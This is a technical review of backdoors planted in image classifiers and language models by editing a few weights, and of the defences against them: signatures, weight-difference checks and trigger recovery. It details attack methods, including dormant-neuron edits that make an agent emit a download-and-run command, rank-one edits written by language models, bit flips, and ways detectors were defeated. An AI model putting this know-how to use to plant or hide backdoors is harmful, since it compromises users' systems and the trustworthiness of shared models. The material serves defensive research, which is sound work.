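# Detecting and removing backdoors made by editing a few model parameters

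## Backdoors written into weights, and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a pair of sunglasses or an ordinary string of text. The payload is the output the trigger produces, such as a wrong class from an image classifier or a fixed command from a language model. Without the trigger, the model works as expected, so it passes its users' usual tests. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced an attack on a face recognition network. The backdoored network classified 97.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but it identified everyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person.

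Many language models now work as agents, which run commands on a computer for their users, so a backdoor in one can do more harm than misreading a face. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload for such a model, a short command that downloads and runs whatever script the attacker has put online. The model has to produce the command only once, because the rest of the damage happens outside the model.

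### Poisoned data and edited weights

The earliest attacks, in 2017, poisoned the training data. The attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that class during ordinary training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, poisoning a tenth of the data made the attack succeed more than 99% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.17% (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*).

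An attacker who can write to a finished model can add a backdoor by editing its parameters directly. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to trained image classifiers without using the training data, and the backdoor worked on at least 96% of triggered inputs in every model they edited. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the altered weights. It had no task data and never ran the target networks while editing, and the backdoor worked on every triggered test image.

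Defenders were slow to take direct edits seriously. Guo and colleagues left them out of their survey, citing the edits' inflexibility and "limited interest". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), now gives the two routes separate names, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. It sorts most defences against backdoors into three families: cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting and repairing the trained model. Cleaning the training data doesn't help against a direct edit, because the edit leaves no poisoned examples for a filter to detect as odd clusters.

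Defenders can still use trigger reconstruction and model inspection on edited models. But researchers developed most of these methods against backdoors from poisoned data, and Hong and colleagues argue that some depend on side effects of poisoning that a careful edit avoids. A method's success on poisoned models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on edited ones.

### Neurons, logits and a toy backdoor

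A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. The calculation runs in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The usual function in image classifiers is ReLU, which turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. At the end of the network, every class gets a score called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. A language model does the same with tokens, the words or pieces of words that might come next.

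The weights between two layers form a matrix. A neuron's incoming weights are one row or column of that matrix, and they determine which inputs activate the neuron. Its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to later layers.

A backdoor can live in a single neuron. Take one ReLU neuron that feeds straight into the logits of an image classifier, with an outgoing weight of 2 to the target class:

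| Input | Neuron's score | Neuron's output | Added to the target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3 | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Triggered | 5 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Suppose the correct class normally leads the target class by 4. On a triggered image, the target class gains 10 and wins by 6. Any outgoing weight above 0.8 would be enough to overcome the lead. On a clean image, the neuron adds 0. If it also output 0 on clean images before the attacker rewrote it, the edited network gives exactly the same outputs as the original on every clean image, so testing on clean images cannot distinguish them.

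A neuron like this is dormant, meaning it stays near zero on ordinary inputs, so switching it off changes almost nothing. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is exactly zero. The smoother activation functions in current language models rarely output exactly zero, so Zeng and colleagues instead force a group of neurons off and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. In two of their models, switching off 128 final-layer neurons at once changed these probabilities very little, so an attacker has many spare neurons to choose from.

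Unlike in the toy example, a real neuron's scores vary from input to input. Hong and colleagues found that even in the neurons that best separated clean from triggered inputs, the activations for the two overlapped until they altered the weights. An edited neuron may therefore also respond slightly to clean inputs, and a defender can look for that response.

### Three meanings of "a small edit"

Papers on these attacks tend to stress how small the edit is, but they measure smallness in different ways.

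One way to measure an edit is by the number of parameters it changes. A sparse edit changes very few and leaves the rest exactly as they were. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002% of them, or between 5,000 and 6,000.

Rank measures how simple the pattern of change is, rather than how many weights change. In a rank-one edit, the simplest kind, the change to a weight matrix is the product of one column *u* and one row *v*, so the entry in row *i* and column *j* changes by *u*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers define the whole edit, yet it can alter all 16,777,216 entries. LoRA, a way of retraining a model with fewer resources by learning a low-rank change, can likewise alter far more weights than the number of parameters it trains, and *Can LLMs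 Write Backdoors?* warns against confusing the two numbers.

An edit can also be measured by its numerical size, usually with the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting every entry of that matrix by 0.0001 gives a norm of about 0.41, and so does shifting a single entry by 0.41. The first edit is spread over nearly seventeen million entries, while in the second the changed entry may stand out from its neighbours. Flipping a single bit can change a weight far more. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

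| Change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Entries changed | Rank of the change | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 1 | 1 | Negligible to enormous, depending on the bit |
| One neuron's incoming weights rewritten | Up to 4,096 | 1 | Often large |
| Rank-one edit with no zeros in *u* or *v* | 16,777,216 | 1 | Can be tiny |
| Ordinary retraining | Nearly all | Usually high | Usually small |

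The edits in the first three rows all have rank one, so a defender can't infer from the term "rank-one edit" how many entries were altered. An attacker can also combine types of edit. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a sparse change by adding random noise to the same columns of the matrix.

Tanveer points out that an edit can be small in any of the three senses and still be detectable. According to Hong and colleagues, a defender may be able to wipe out changes that are small in size with random noise or a little retraining, while large changes may show up as outliers among the weights. Their own attack tries to avoid both problems.

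### What the defender may have

Guo and colleagues separate white-box defenders, who can read the weights and activations, from black-box defenders, who see only inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads an open model is a white-box defender, while a customer of a hosted model is usually a black-box defender. Five things besides access to the weights also affect what a defender can do.

The most useful thing a defender can have is a trusted copy, a version of the same model known to predate any tampering. Comparing the two shows what has changed, while a defender without a copy can only check whether something looks odd. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, its final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found detection significantly easier when the suspect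 model descended from a known source model. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, is a poor substitute unless it comes from a trustworthy source. It shows that the file is the expected one, and as Tanveer notes, a checksum that arrives with a malicious model is no evidence of good behaviour. Many users have neither a trusted copy nor a trustworthy checksum, and must judge a model from the delivered parameters alone.

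With clean data, meaning ordinary inputs with correct labels, a defender can see which neurons are dormant and check whether a repair has damaged the model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, assumes the defender has both clean data and computing power. The amount of computing power needed varies widely by method. A defender can calculate simple statistics of the weights without running the model. *Neural Cleanse* runs a separate search for every class to reconstruct a trigger, and some detectors are themselves models that, according to NIST, need thousands of specially trained example models to learn from.

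Defenders less often have a suspected trigger. When they do, they can run the same input with and without it and see which activations change. In the toy network, one neuron's activation jumps from 0 to 5. The last resource is access to the running machine, which is needed when bits flip in memory after the model has loaded. The file on disk is still clean, so only someone who can examine the copy in memory will find the change.

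### Four tasks and how to measure them

Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether the model has one. Locating it means finding the altered weights. Removing it means making the trigger stop working while the model keeps its abilities. Preventing it means stopping the edit from being written or loaded, for instance by controlling who can write to the weights. In the toy network, a detector only has to flag the model. Locating the backdoor means identifying the neuron, and removing it requires bringing that neuron's contribution on triggered images below 4.

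These tasks don't always depend on one another. A defender can reconstruct a trigger without knowing which weights respond to it, and can clean a model without first establishing that it has a backdoor. However, Reese and colleagues warn that cleaning always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean. Detection can also raise false alarms, because a clean model may have learned a bad shortcut from its training data, and an input pattern that exploits the shortcut behaves much like a trigger. False alarms from ordinary misclassification were a major issue throughout TrojAI.

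Two measures describe the backdoor itself. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, since a model without a backdoor would also assign them to that class. For a payload of several tokens, Zeng and colleagues count a success only if the whole sequence appears. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. One edit in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* raised it from 72.70% to 73.40%.

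Detectors are measured by their true positive rate, the share of tampered models they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean models they flag by mistake. Zeng and colleagues report rates of 91.4% and 9.7% for a detector that works without a trusted copy. Whether that is good depends on how common tampering is. If a site scans 1,000 models and 10 carry an edit, this detector will flag about 9 of the 10 along with about 96 clean models, so someone will have to examine about 105 models to find the 9 tampered ones.

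Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the shares of tampered and clean models they flag both depend on the threshold the user sets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure because its early detectors often classified models correctly but with badly calibrated probabilities. AUROC suits a competition better than a decision about one model, because a detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still catch no tampered models at any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of clean ones.

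For repairs, TrojAI multiplied two fractions and called the result fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. That result may be acceptable in a system that sorts photographs, but if a backdoor makes an agent run a download command, a trigger that works one time in ten still lets the attacker take over the machine.

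## The edits that defences have been tested on

Researchers have tested their detectors and repairs on fairly few published edits. An early one, *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan, 2019), flips individual bits in an image classifier. The newest all appeared in November 2026 and target language models: Tanveer's edit of Phi-2, the edits to dormant neurons that Zeng and colleagues call Lazarus, and the 18 edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). For those 18, DeepSeek Flash, a cheap commercial language model, chose the layer and wrote the change, at an average cost of $1.74 per edited model.

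| Edit | Model | What changes | How much | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TBT*, 2019 | ResNet-18 image classifier | Single bits | 84 of 88 million bits | 92% | On par with the original |
| Hong and colleagues, 2021 | Several image classifiers | Neurons and image filters | 3–10% of neurons per layer | 96–100% | −3 to +2 points |
| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues), 2026 | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Last feed-forward layer | 7 of over 12,000 neurons | 98.7–98.9%, running freely | Not measured |
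| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues), 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Last feed-forward layer | 6 neurons | 83.7%, on recorded text | −4.5 to 0 points, depending on the benchmark |
| 17 rank-one edits (Liu, Xu and colleagues), 2026 | Three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters | One matrix, or two in one case | 3.7 to 26.6 million parameters | 92–100%, choosing between two labels | −0.7 to +4.7 points |
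| Single-neuron edit (Liu, Xu and colleagues), 2026 | Llama-3.2-1B | One neuron in the last block | 6,144 parameters (0.0005%) | 99.8%, choosing between two labels | 0 |
| Phi-2 edit (Tanveer), 2026 | Phi-2 | First and last matrices | 6,092 parameters (0.0002%) | One exact output, no rate | Not measured |

### Image classifiers

The classifier in *TBT* sorts small photographs into ten classes. The edit flips roughly one bit in a million, changing at most 84 weights. The flips happen in the memory of a running machine, through a hardware fault called Rowhammer. When a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip, bits in neighbouring rows can change.

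Two attacks from 2025 reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. OneFlip works on full-precision models. SoleFlip works on quantised models, which store each weight as a small whole number to save memory, and had a mean success rate of 98.9%. In a 32-bit weight, one flip can produce an extremely large value, which a defender could find with a simple range check. That check doesn't work on 8-bit whole numbers, because one flip changes the value by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256 and the result is always within the range the format allows.

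Hong and colleagues make much larger changes. In the fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, they alter 3% to 10% of the neurons. They change those neurons' incoming weights and biases and, at the end of the network, their connections to the target class. In convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across an image, they also replace some filters, typically one to three in the first layer.

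Rewriting the incoming weights of 5% of a layer's neurons changes up to 5% of that layer's weights, so this edit is sparse only in a loose sense. A defender would struggle to spot the replacement filters by weight size, because they contain no weight larger than the largest already in the layer. Hong and colleagues also avoid filters that barely activate on clean images, so the altered filters aren't dormant. An attacker has many filters to choose from, since changing any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network lowered its accuracy by less than 5%.

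Data Free Backdoor Attacks (2024) also writes a backdoor directly into a trained classifier. It changes only a few parameters and needs no data.

### Language models

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part made of neurons. In most current models, a feed-forward neuron has three sets of weights. Two determine how strongly the neuron activates, and the third determines what it adds to the model's running result.

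Lazarus rewrites all three lists of weights for each of a few dormant neurons in the last block. Each neuron raises the score of one payload token when that token is due. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker, and it took six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B and seven in Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Editing seven neurons rewrites 21 lists of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

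The size of the edit depends on what the payload has to do. Agent programs run a model's command only if it is formatted correctly, and the required format differs between programs. Zeng and colleagues used 60 neurons for a single edit meant to work across formats. In triggered cases, the model predicted the complete command, including formatting, 75% of the time for one agent program and 26% for another. The figure was 40% for a third program, whose format was not used in making the edit. In 88 of the 96 failures on the weakest format, every token of the command was right and only the formatting around it was wrong, so the low score should give defenders little reassurance.

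Lazarus also comes in two versions, which disturb ordinary behaviour to very different degrees. The attacker can calculate the new weights directly, or can then refine them with a short optimisation. Zeng and colleagues measured the disturbance as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical next-token probabilities. With one kind of trigger on Nemotron, the calculated version scored 2.82 on inputs without the trigger, and the refined version scored 0.002. Detecting the calculated version by its odd behaviour is therefore little evidence that a defence can detect the refined one.

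The edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* do a simpler job. The model classifies film and business reviews as positive or negative. The trigger is a section sign after the review, and the payload is the label "Negative". In 17 of the 18 runs, DeepSeek Flash made a rank-one change to the matrix holding the feed-forward neurons' outgoing weights. In one of those 17, it also changed an attention matrix. In the remaining run, it rewrote one neuron, changing 2,048 weights in each of three matrices.

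The backdoors carried over well to the kind of review that DeepSeek Flash hadn't worked with, with a mean success rate of 97.6%, although the rate fell to 75.6% in one run. Strings that resemble the trigger, such as two section signs in a row, could also set them off. In the worst run, such a string raised the error rate on one class of reviews by 17 percentage points, so an ordinary user could set off a backdoor like that by accident.

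Tanveer's Phi-2 edit changes the embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output projection, which turns the final hidden state into logits. It leaves the feed-forward neurons unchanged. On eight ordinary prompts, the edit did not change the model's most likely next token at any position tested. The payload was a short marker word. An attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer, structured request for an action failed after 10,000 optimisation steps.

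The Phi-2 result isn't typical of Tanveer's experiments. The same procedure, at its standard setting, produced the short marker in 8 of the 18 models tried. For six models, Tanveer also compared a saved edited copy with the original, and only three of the saved copies still produced the marker. The edit had little effect on Phi-2's other output, but it changed Llama-3.2-3B's most likely next token at about 13% of positions. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to 10,894, enough damage for a user to notice within a sentence or two.

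BadEdit (2024) is the best-known example of an older approach. Zeng and colleagues describe it as treating backdoor planting as knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing a fact that a model has learned. ROME, a standard method in that family, makes a rank-one change to feed-forward weights in the middle of the network. Tanveer built an edit in this style in GPT-2, a small older model, and the model produced the exact target. According to Zeng and colleagues, such edits give less control over exact wording as the target gets longer, so they suit a label or a short phrase better than a command in which every character must be correct.

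### What the success rates measure

An image classifier gives its whole answer at once, whereas a language model generates one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. The result for a language model therefore depends on how much of the text the model generated itself.

Zeng and colleagues obtained most of their figures from recorded text. They took a transcript of an agent at work, stopped where the payload should begin, and checked whether the model's top prediction was the right token. They then supplied the right token and checked the next prediction, repeating this to the end of the payload. A model that passes this test would write the whole payload from that point if it always chose its most likely token. The test doesn't show whether the model would reach that point unaided, and it doesn't account for the random sampling that many systems use to choose tokens. Under such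 sampling, a model that gives each of seven payload tokens a 98% chance would produce all seven only about 87% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also let the edited Nemotron model write freely, with real responses from the tools it called. The payload appeared in 98.9% of runs when the trigger was in the user's request, and in 98.7% when the trigger appeared later in the agent's work. These rates are close to those from recorded text, and they are the only success rates among the language-model edits that come from a model running freely over many cases. In the tests of the second kind of trigger, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of runs where the trigger was absent, or about 3 of 2,169. The tests on recorded text had found no such cases.

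There are no such figures for Qwen, where the attack was weaker. Zeng and colleagues' edit succeeded in 98.2% of validation cases during tuning, but in 83.7% of cases on the final test set. The final test also included an agent program that hadn't been used in tuning, which may explain some of the drop. Unfamiliar tasks don't seem to be the cause, since the success rate on new tasks alone was 84.8%.

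Liu, Xu and colleagues compared their models' scores for two possible next tokens, "Positive" and "Negative", and counted a success when the trigger put "Negative" ahead on a positive review. The models didn't generate any text, so this is closer to testing an image classifier than an agent, and the 99.2% average shouldn't be compared directly with Nemotron's 98.9%. Tanveer's Phi-2 model did write freely, always choosing the most likely token, but the result is a single successful output, which proves that the backdoor exists but gives almost no information about how often it works.

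The figures for lost accuracy should also be read with caution. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and each of the two edited versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The edited models lost between 0 and 4.2 points on two sets of competition maths problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that average scores on seven multiple-choice tests changed by less than a tenth of a point.

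### Where to look, and for what

Many of the language-model edits are in the last block. Lazarus puts them there by design, and DeepSeek Flash, which had no instructions about where to edit, edited the last block in 17 of 18 runs. Near the start of the network, a section sign has almost the same representation whether it stands alone or next to another one. By the last block, attention has mixed in the surrounding text, which makes the trigger much easier to tell apart from its near neighbours and the block a good place to edit. In one Llama run, the separation was 1.5 to 5 times at the input and 60 times at the end.

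Only one run edited elsewhere, halfway up a Qwen model. It changed the norm of the edited matrix by 7.6%, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% in the other five Qwen runs, and the model lost 6.25 points on a maths test.

Even so, a defender who checks only the last feed-forward layer will miss the Phi-2 edit, which is in the embedding and output projection, and ROME-style edits, which are in the middle layers. An attacker who expects a check of the last layer might well accept more side effects and edit somewhere else. The edit halfway through the model still worked on 99% of triggered reviews, despite its side effects.

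Sparse and low-rank edits call for different searches, as the two kinds in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* show. One of the rank-one edits to Llama changed 16.7 million weights but moved the norm of the matrix by only 0.29%. The typical change was therefore about 0.3% of a typical weight, far too small to notice by checking weights one at a time. The single-neuron edit to the same model left 99.9995% of the parameters untouched, but it moved the norm of the most affected of its three matrices by 8.6%. Only one neuron out of 8,192 changed in that matrix, so that neuron's weights changed on average by nearly eight times the size of a typical weight in the matrix.

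A search for unusual neurons has a fair chance of detecting the single-neuron edit and Lazarus, which is also sparse. It is much less likely to detect the rank-one edits, which change no neuron much and instead show tampering through a simple pattern shared by all the small changes. That pattern is easy to see after subtracting a trusted copy, but much harder to see in the edited matrix alone. Hong and colleagues' edits fit neither description well because they make moderate changes to many neurons in several layers.

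A defender also has to know which copy of the weights to examine. All the language-model edits here are in the saved file. Liu, Xu and colleagues confirmed this by shutting down the editing session, loading the saved weights in a fresh process and finding the backdoor still there. Zeng and colleagues recount a 2023 demonstration in which researchers made a rank-one edit to the language model GPT-J-6B so that it stated a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues also point out that people often run a quantised, retrained or merged version of a model instead of the original release. A malicious change can be hidden among the legitimate differences between those versions and the official file.

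The bit flips in *TBT* exist only in memory, so no check of the file on disk will find them. Reloading the model from that file restores the original weights, but an attacker who still has access to the machine can flip the bits again. If someone saves the altered weights to disk, the flips become an ordinary sparse edit, and a comparison with a trusted copy will show every flip.

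## Comparing the model with a trusted copy

A defender who has a trusted copy should first check whether the suspect file is identical to it. If the two match exactly, the suspect file can't contain an edit that the trusted copy lacks, whatever the trigger or attack method.

### Hashes and signatures

The quickest way to compare two files is to compare their cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number called a digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and constructing another file with the same digest is infeasible in practice. The defender needs only the trusted copy's digest, not the copy itself, but must get it from a source the attacker couldn't alter. This check would catch every saved edit described so far.

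A mismatch between digests doesn't show which weights changed or by how much, and the cause may be harmless. Saving the same weights in another format, or splitting them across files differently, changes the digest but not the model's behavior. After a mismatch, the defender needs the trusted copy itself, to subtract its weights from the model's, which gives only zeros for unchanged matrices. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy and one matrix out of hundreds has non-zero differences, the defender has both detected and located the edit.

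Hashing time is proportional to file size. At 2 gigabytes a second, a processor needs 8 seconds for a 16-gigabyte model and over 8 minutes for a 1-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this is too slow for checking large models at every stage of production, and moves the hashing to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

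A digital signature gives users a digest they can trust. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the digests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key made the signature and the files haven't changed since. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a standard format for model signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool that checks a model against its signature and the identity of the claimed signer. The tool can also use a public log of signing events. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can verify a signature against this log.

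Some systems instead use a secret key shared between the producer and the user. *Modelstamp* (2026) offers this option and describes its weaknesses. Anyone who can check a file with the shared key can also approve a replacement. An attacker can also reuse an old approval, because nothing in it shows that it is current.

A valid signature doesn't mean the model is safe. Zeng and colleagues warn about employees who can change the weights before release. If one of them adds a backdoor before the company signs the model, the backdoored version will have a valid signature. An attacker can also sign a malicious upload, so the user has to check that the signer is the expected one. Signatures still make tampering riskier for attackers. Google (2023) noted that an altered model like the one in the GPT-J demonstration would either fail the check or lead investigators to whoever signed it.

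According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to enforce the signature check themselves when their servers download a model. *Sentry* (2025) calls for verification at every step, since attackers can tamper with a model at several stages on its way to users.

### When every weight differs

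The original model's digest cannot be used to check a quantised, retrained or merged version. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) sums up this problem for quantised models. Each conversion needs a new signature, which only shows who did the conversion.

The best solution is to repeat the conversion. If the process is deterministic, a defender who quantises the trusted original with the same software and settings should get the same file, and can then compare digests as before. A merge can be checked the same way if its source models, method and settings are public. Downloading the signed original and converting it oneself is simpler still. For a model retrained with LoRA, the publisher can supply the low-rank change as a separate file. The defender can then hash the base model and inspect only the small added file.

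If the defender can't repeat a quantisation, they can still check whether any weight differs from the trusted copy by more than rounding would allow. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step, so a larger difference needs another explanation. This limit doesn't hold for quantisation methods that adjust weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. The check also misses edits that change each weight by less than half a step.

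Retraining has no such limit, so the defender has to look at how the differences are distributed. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared base. They reason that retraining and quantisation change weights broadly, while a backdoor in a few neurons makes large changes to a few rows or columns of weights. The defender therefore calculates the norm of the change separately for each neuron's row or column.

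Tanveer applied a version of this check to the edited Phi-2. The check computes the norm of each row's difference from the trusted copy, converts it to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average for that matrix), and flags any row that scores above 3. The highest score was 226.27, and the check flagged both matrices that the edit had changed.

That score depends on how many rows changed and hardly at all on how large the change was. When one row out of *n* changes and the rest stay the same, its z-score is about √*n*. Phi-2's embedding and output projection each have 51,200 rows, and √51,200 is 226.27. The result therefore confirms that the check works on an otherwise untouched model, where simple subtraction would also find the edit. It doesn't show how well the check would work if someone had also retrained the model.

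Tanveer's tests on Llama-3.2-3B come closer to that question:

| Change to the model | Highest z-score | Matrices changed | Share of all parameters in those matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into feed-forward weights | 20.43 | 3 | 2.35% |
| Backdoor trained in with poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 | 87.7% |
| Harmless retraining | 14.08 | 196 | 87.7% |

The check flagged all three models, including the harmless one. A threshold of 3 is too low for retrained models, and one example of each kind isn't enough to choose a better threshold. The number of changed matrices separates the direct edit from the other two much more clearly. But this count doesn't help if the attacker edits a model that someone has already retrained, because every matrix then differs from the base.

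In that case, how well an edit would stand out depends on how far the retraining moved the weights. This is usually measured as the norm of the change to a matrix, as a percentage of the original matrix's norm. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that light retraining of a small model changed its early matrices by 0.06% to 0.11%. The smallest edit in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* was larger, at 0.29%. In 10 of the 17 rank-one edits, the most affected matrix changed by less than 1%. The single-neuron edit changed three matrices, by 8.58%, 1.69% and 1.25%.

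The single-neuron edit would be easy to find after retraining as light as Khilar's, and hard to hide even with heavy retraining. The edit changed the neuron's weights by nearly eight times their typical size. If retraining changes every neuron's weights by about 0.1%, the edited neuron's weights have changed more than 7,000 times as much as its neighbours'.

The rank-one edits are harder to find because they may not make any single neuron stand out. The norm of the whole matrix is also an unreliable guide. One rank-one edit to Llama changed its matrix by 8.63%, slightly more than the single-neuron edit did, but retraining heavier than Khilar's could hide a change of 0.3%.

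To look for these edits, a defender can apply singular value decomposition to the difference between the two models' matrices, splitting it into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. A rank-one edit puts its entire change into one piece, while a random change spreads across thousands. In a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix, the size of the one edited in Llama, the largest piece of a random change has about 3% of the change's total norm. A rank-one edit could therefore match that piece in size even if the whole random change were thirty times larger than the edit.

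Real retraining doesn't change the weights randomly, though, so the advantage is smaller in practice. LoRA produces low-rank changes, and a harmless LoRA update can look just as concentrated as an edit. When Tanveer changed GPT-2 with only a ROME-style edit, the largest piece accounted for the whole difference. On Phi-2, the same kind of check flagged only one of the two edited matrices.

### Reading the trigger out of the difference

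A difference between the two models can also suggest possible triggers for the defender to test. This is simplest when the edit is to the embedding, where each row belongs to one token. A row that has changed far more than the rest identifies a possible trigger token. In the output projection, such a row identifies a possible payload token. Khilar describes an earlier method, E-PUR, that scores tokens by how far their embedding rows have moved. In one test, the trigger words scored 0.4353 and ordinary words scored less than 0.1.

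Khilar's own method is for backdoors that leave the embedding unchanged. For each token, it takes the vector that the token produces at a given layer of the trusted base model, and multiplies it by the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference:

score of token *k* = average of ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖ over the matrices that read the layer's input

Here Δ*W* is the difference in one matrix and *x*(*k*) is the token's vector. A high score means that the layer's output for that token is now very different. The defender has to run the base model to get the vectors, but not the suspect model.

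The raw scores are nearly useless, because retraining tends to amplify the same directions regardless of what the model is taught. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scores several clean retrained versions of the same base and measures how far each token's score in the suspect model is above their average. The method then takes each token's highest result across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token of at least three letters. In three cases tested with and without the comparison to clean models, the method found the trigger every time with it and never without it.

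The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored ones agreed with the wrong answer. Training also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with correct answers, so finding a familiar-looking phrase wasn't enough. Khilar committed to the method in writing before running the main tests. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two model families. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

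A defender can also use these scores to detect a backdoor, setting the threshold at the highest score among clean models. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained by Khilar at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of each model's changes removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoor in that test. Six clean models are too few for a reliable false positive rate, but the result shows that a defender's clean models can be misleading if they were trained differently from the suspect model.

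Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. When the backdoor was in deeper layers than the scan covered and the scanned layers contained harmless changes, the method failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all eight models whose training had penalised a high score for the trigger, and their attack success rate stayed at 100%. In each of these eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, but other tokens ranked higher once the results were combined. Reporting the top token from each part would have found the trigger, but would also have produced about ten candidates per model and an unknown number of false alarms.

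All these backdoors came from retraining models of at most about half a billion parameters. There are good reasons to doubt that the method would work on direct edits. It scans the early layers, while most of the language-model edits are in the last block. It also covers only the matrices that take in a layer's input, whereas 17 of the 18 edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* changed a matrix of outgoing weights. The method also doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

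Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, studied direct edits, though with a different aim. Companies can use knowledge editing to remove private facts from a model, and the paper shows that someone with the weights from before and after can work out whose facts they removed. The method, KSTER, relies on the formula that ROME uses for its rank-one change:

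Δ*W* = *r* *k*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*)

The vector *k* is the edited layer's input at the last token of the subject, the person or thing that the fact is about. The vector *r* is the change that the edit makes to the layer's output for that subject. *C* is a table of how the layer's ordinary inputs vary together, which ROME uses to limit side effects. The denominator is a single number.

Multiplying Δ*W* by *C* cancels *C*⁻¹ and leaves a matrix in which every row is a multiple of *k*. KSTER then runs each candidate subject through the original model in a generic sentence and looks for the subject whose vector points in the same direction as *k*. A generic sentence works because a subject's vector barely changes between sentences.

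KSTER identified the subject of every ROME edit in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, with candidates drawn from 2,000 test examples. For methods that change 10, 50 or 100 facts at once, it recovered 93% to 100% of the subjects. Comparing the two models' outputs without looking at the weights recovered as few as 43%. An estimate of *C* from 100 text samples worked almost as well as one from 100,000.

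Sun and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the same technique to look for backdoors. In a ROME-style backdoor the trigger replaces the subject, so KSTER should be able to recognise it, but only if it is on the list of candidates. Triggers are harder to list than famous names because a trigger can be any string. The tests also used models in which the edit was the only change. If someone had also retrained the model, the defender would first have to separate the edit from the other changes.

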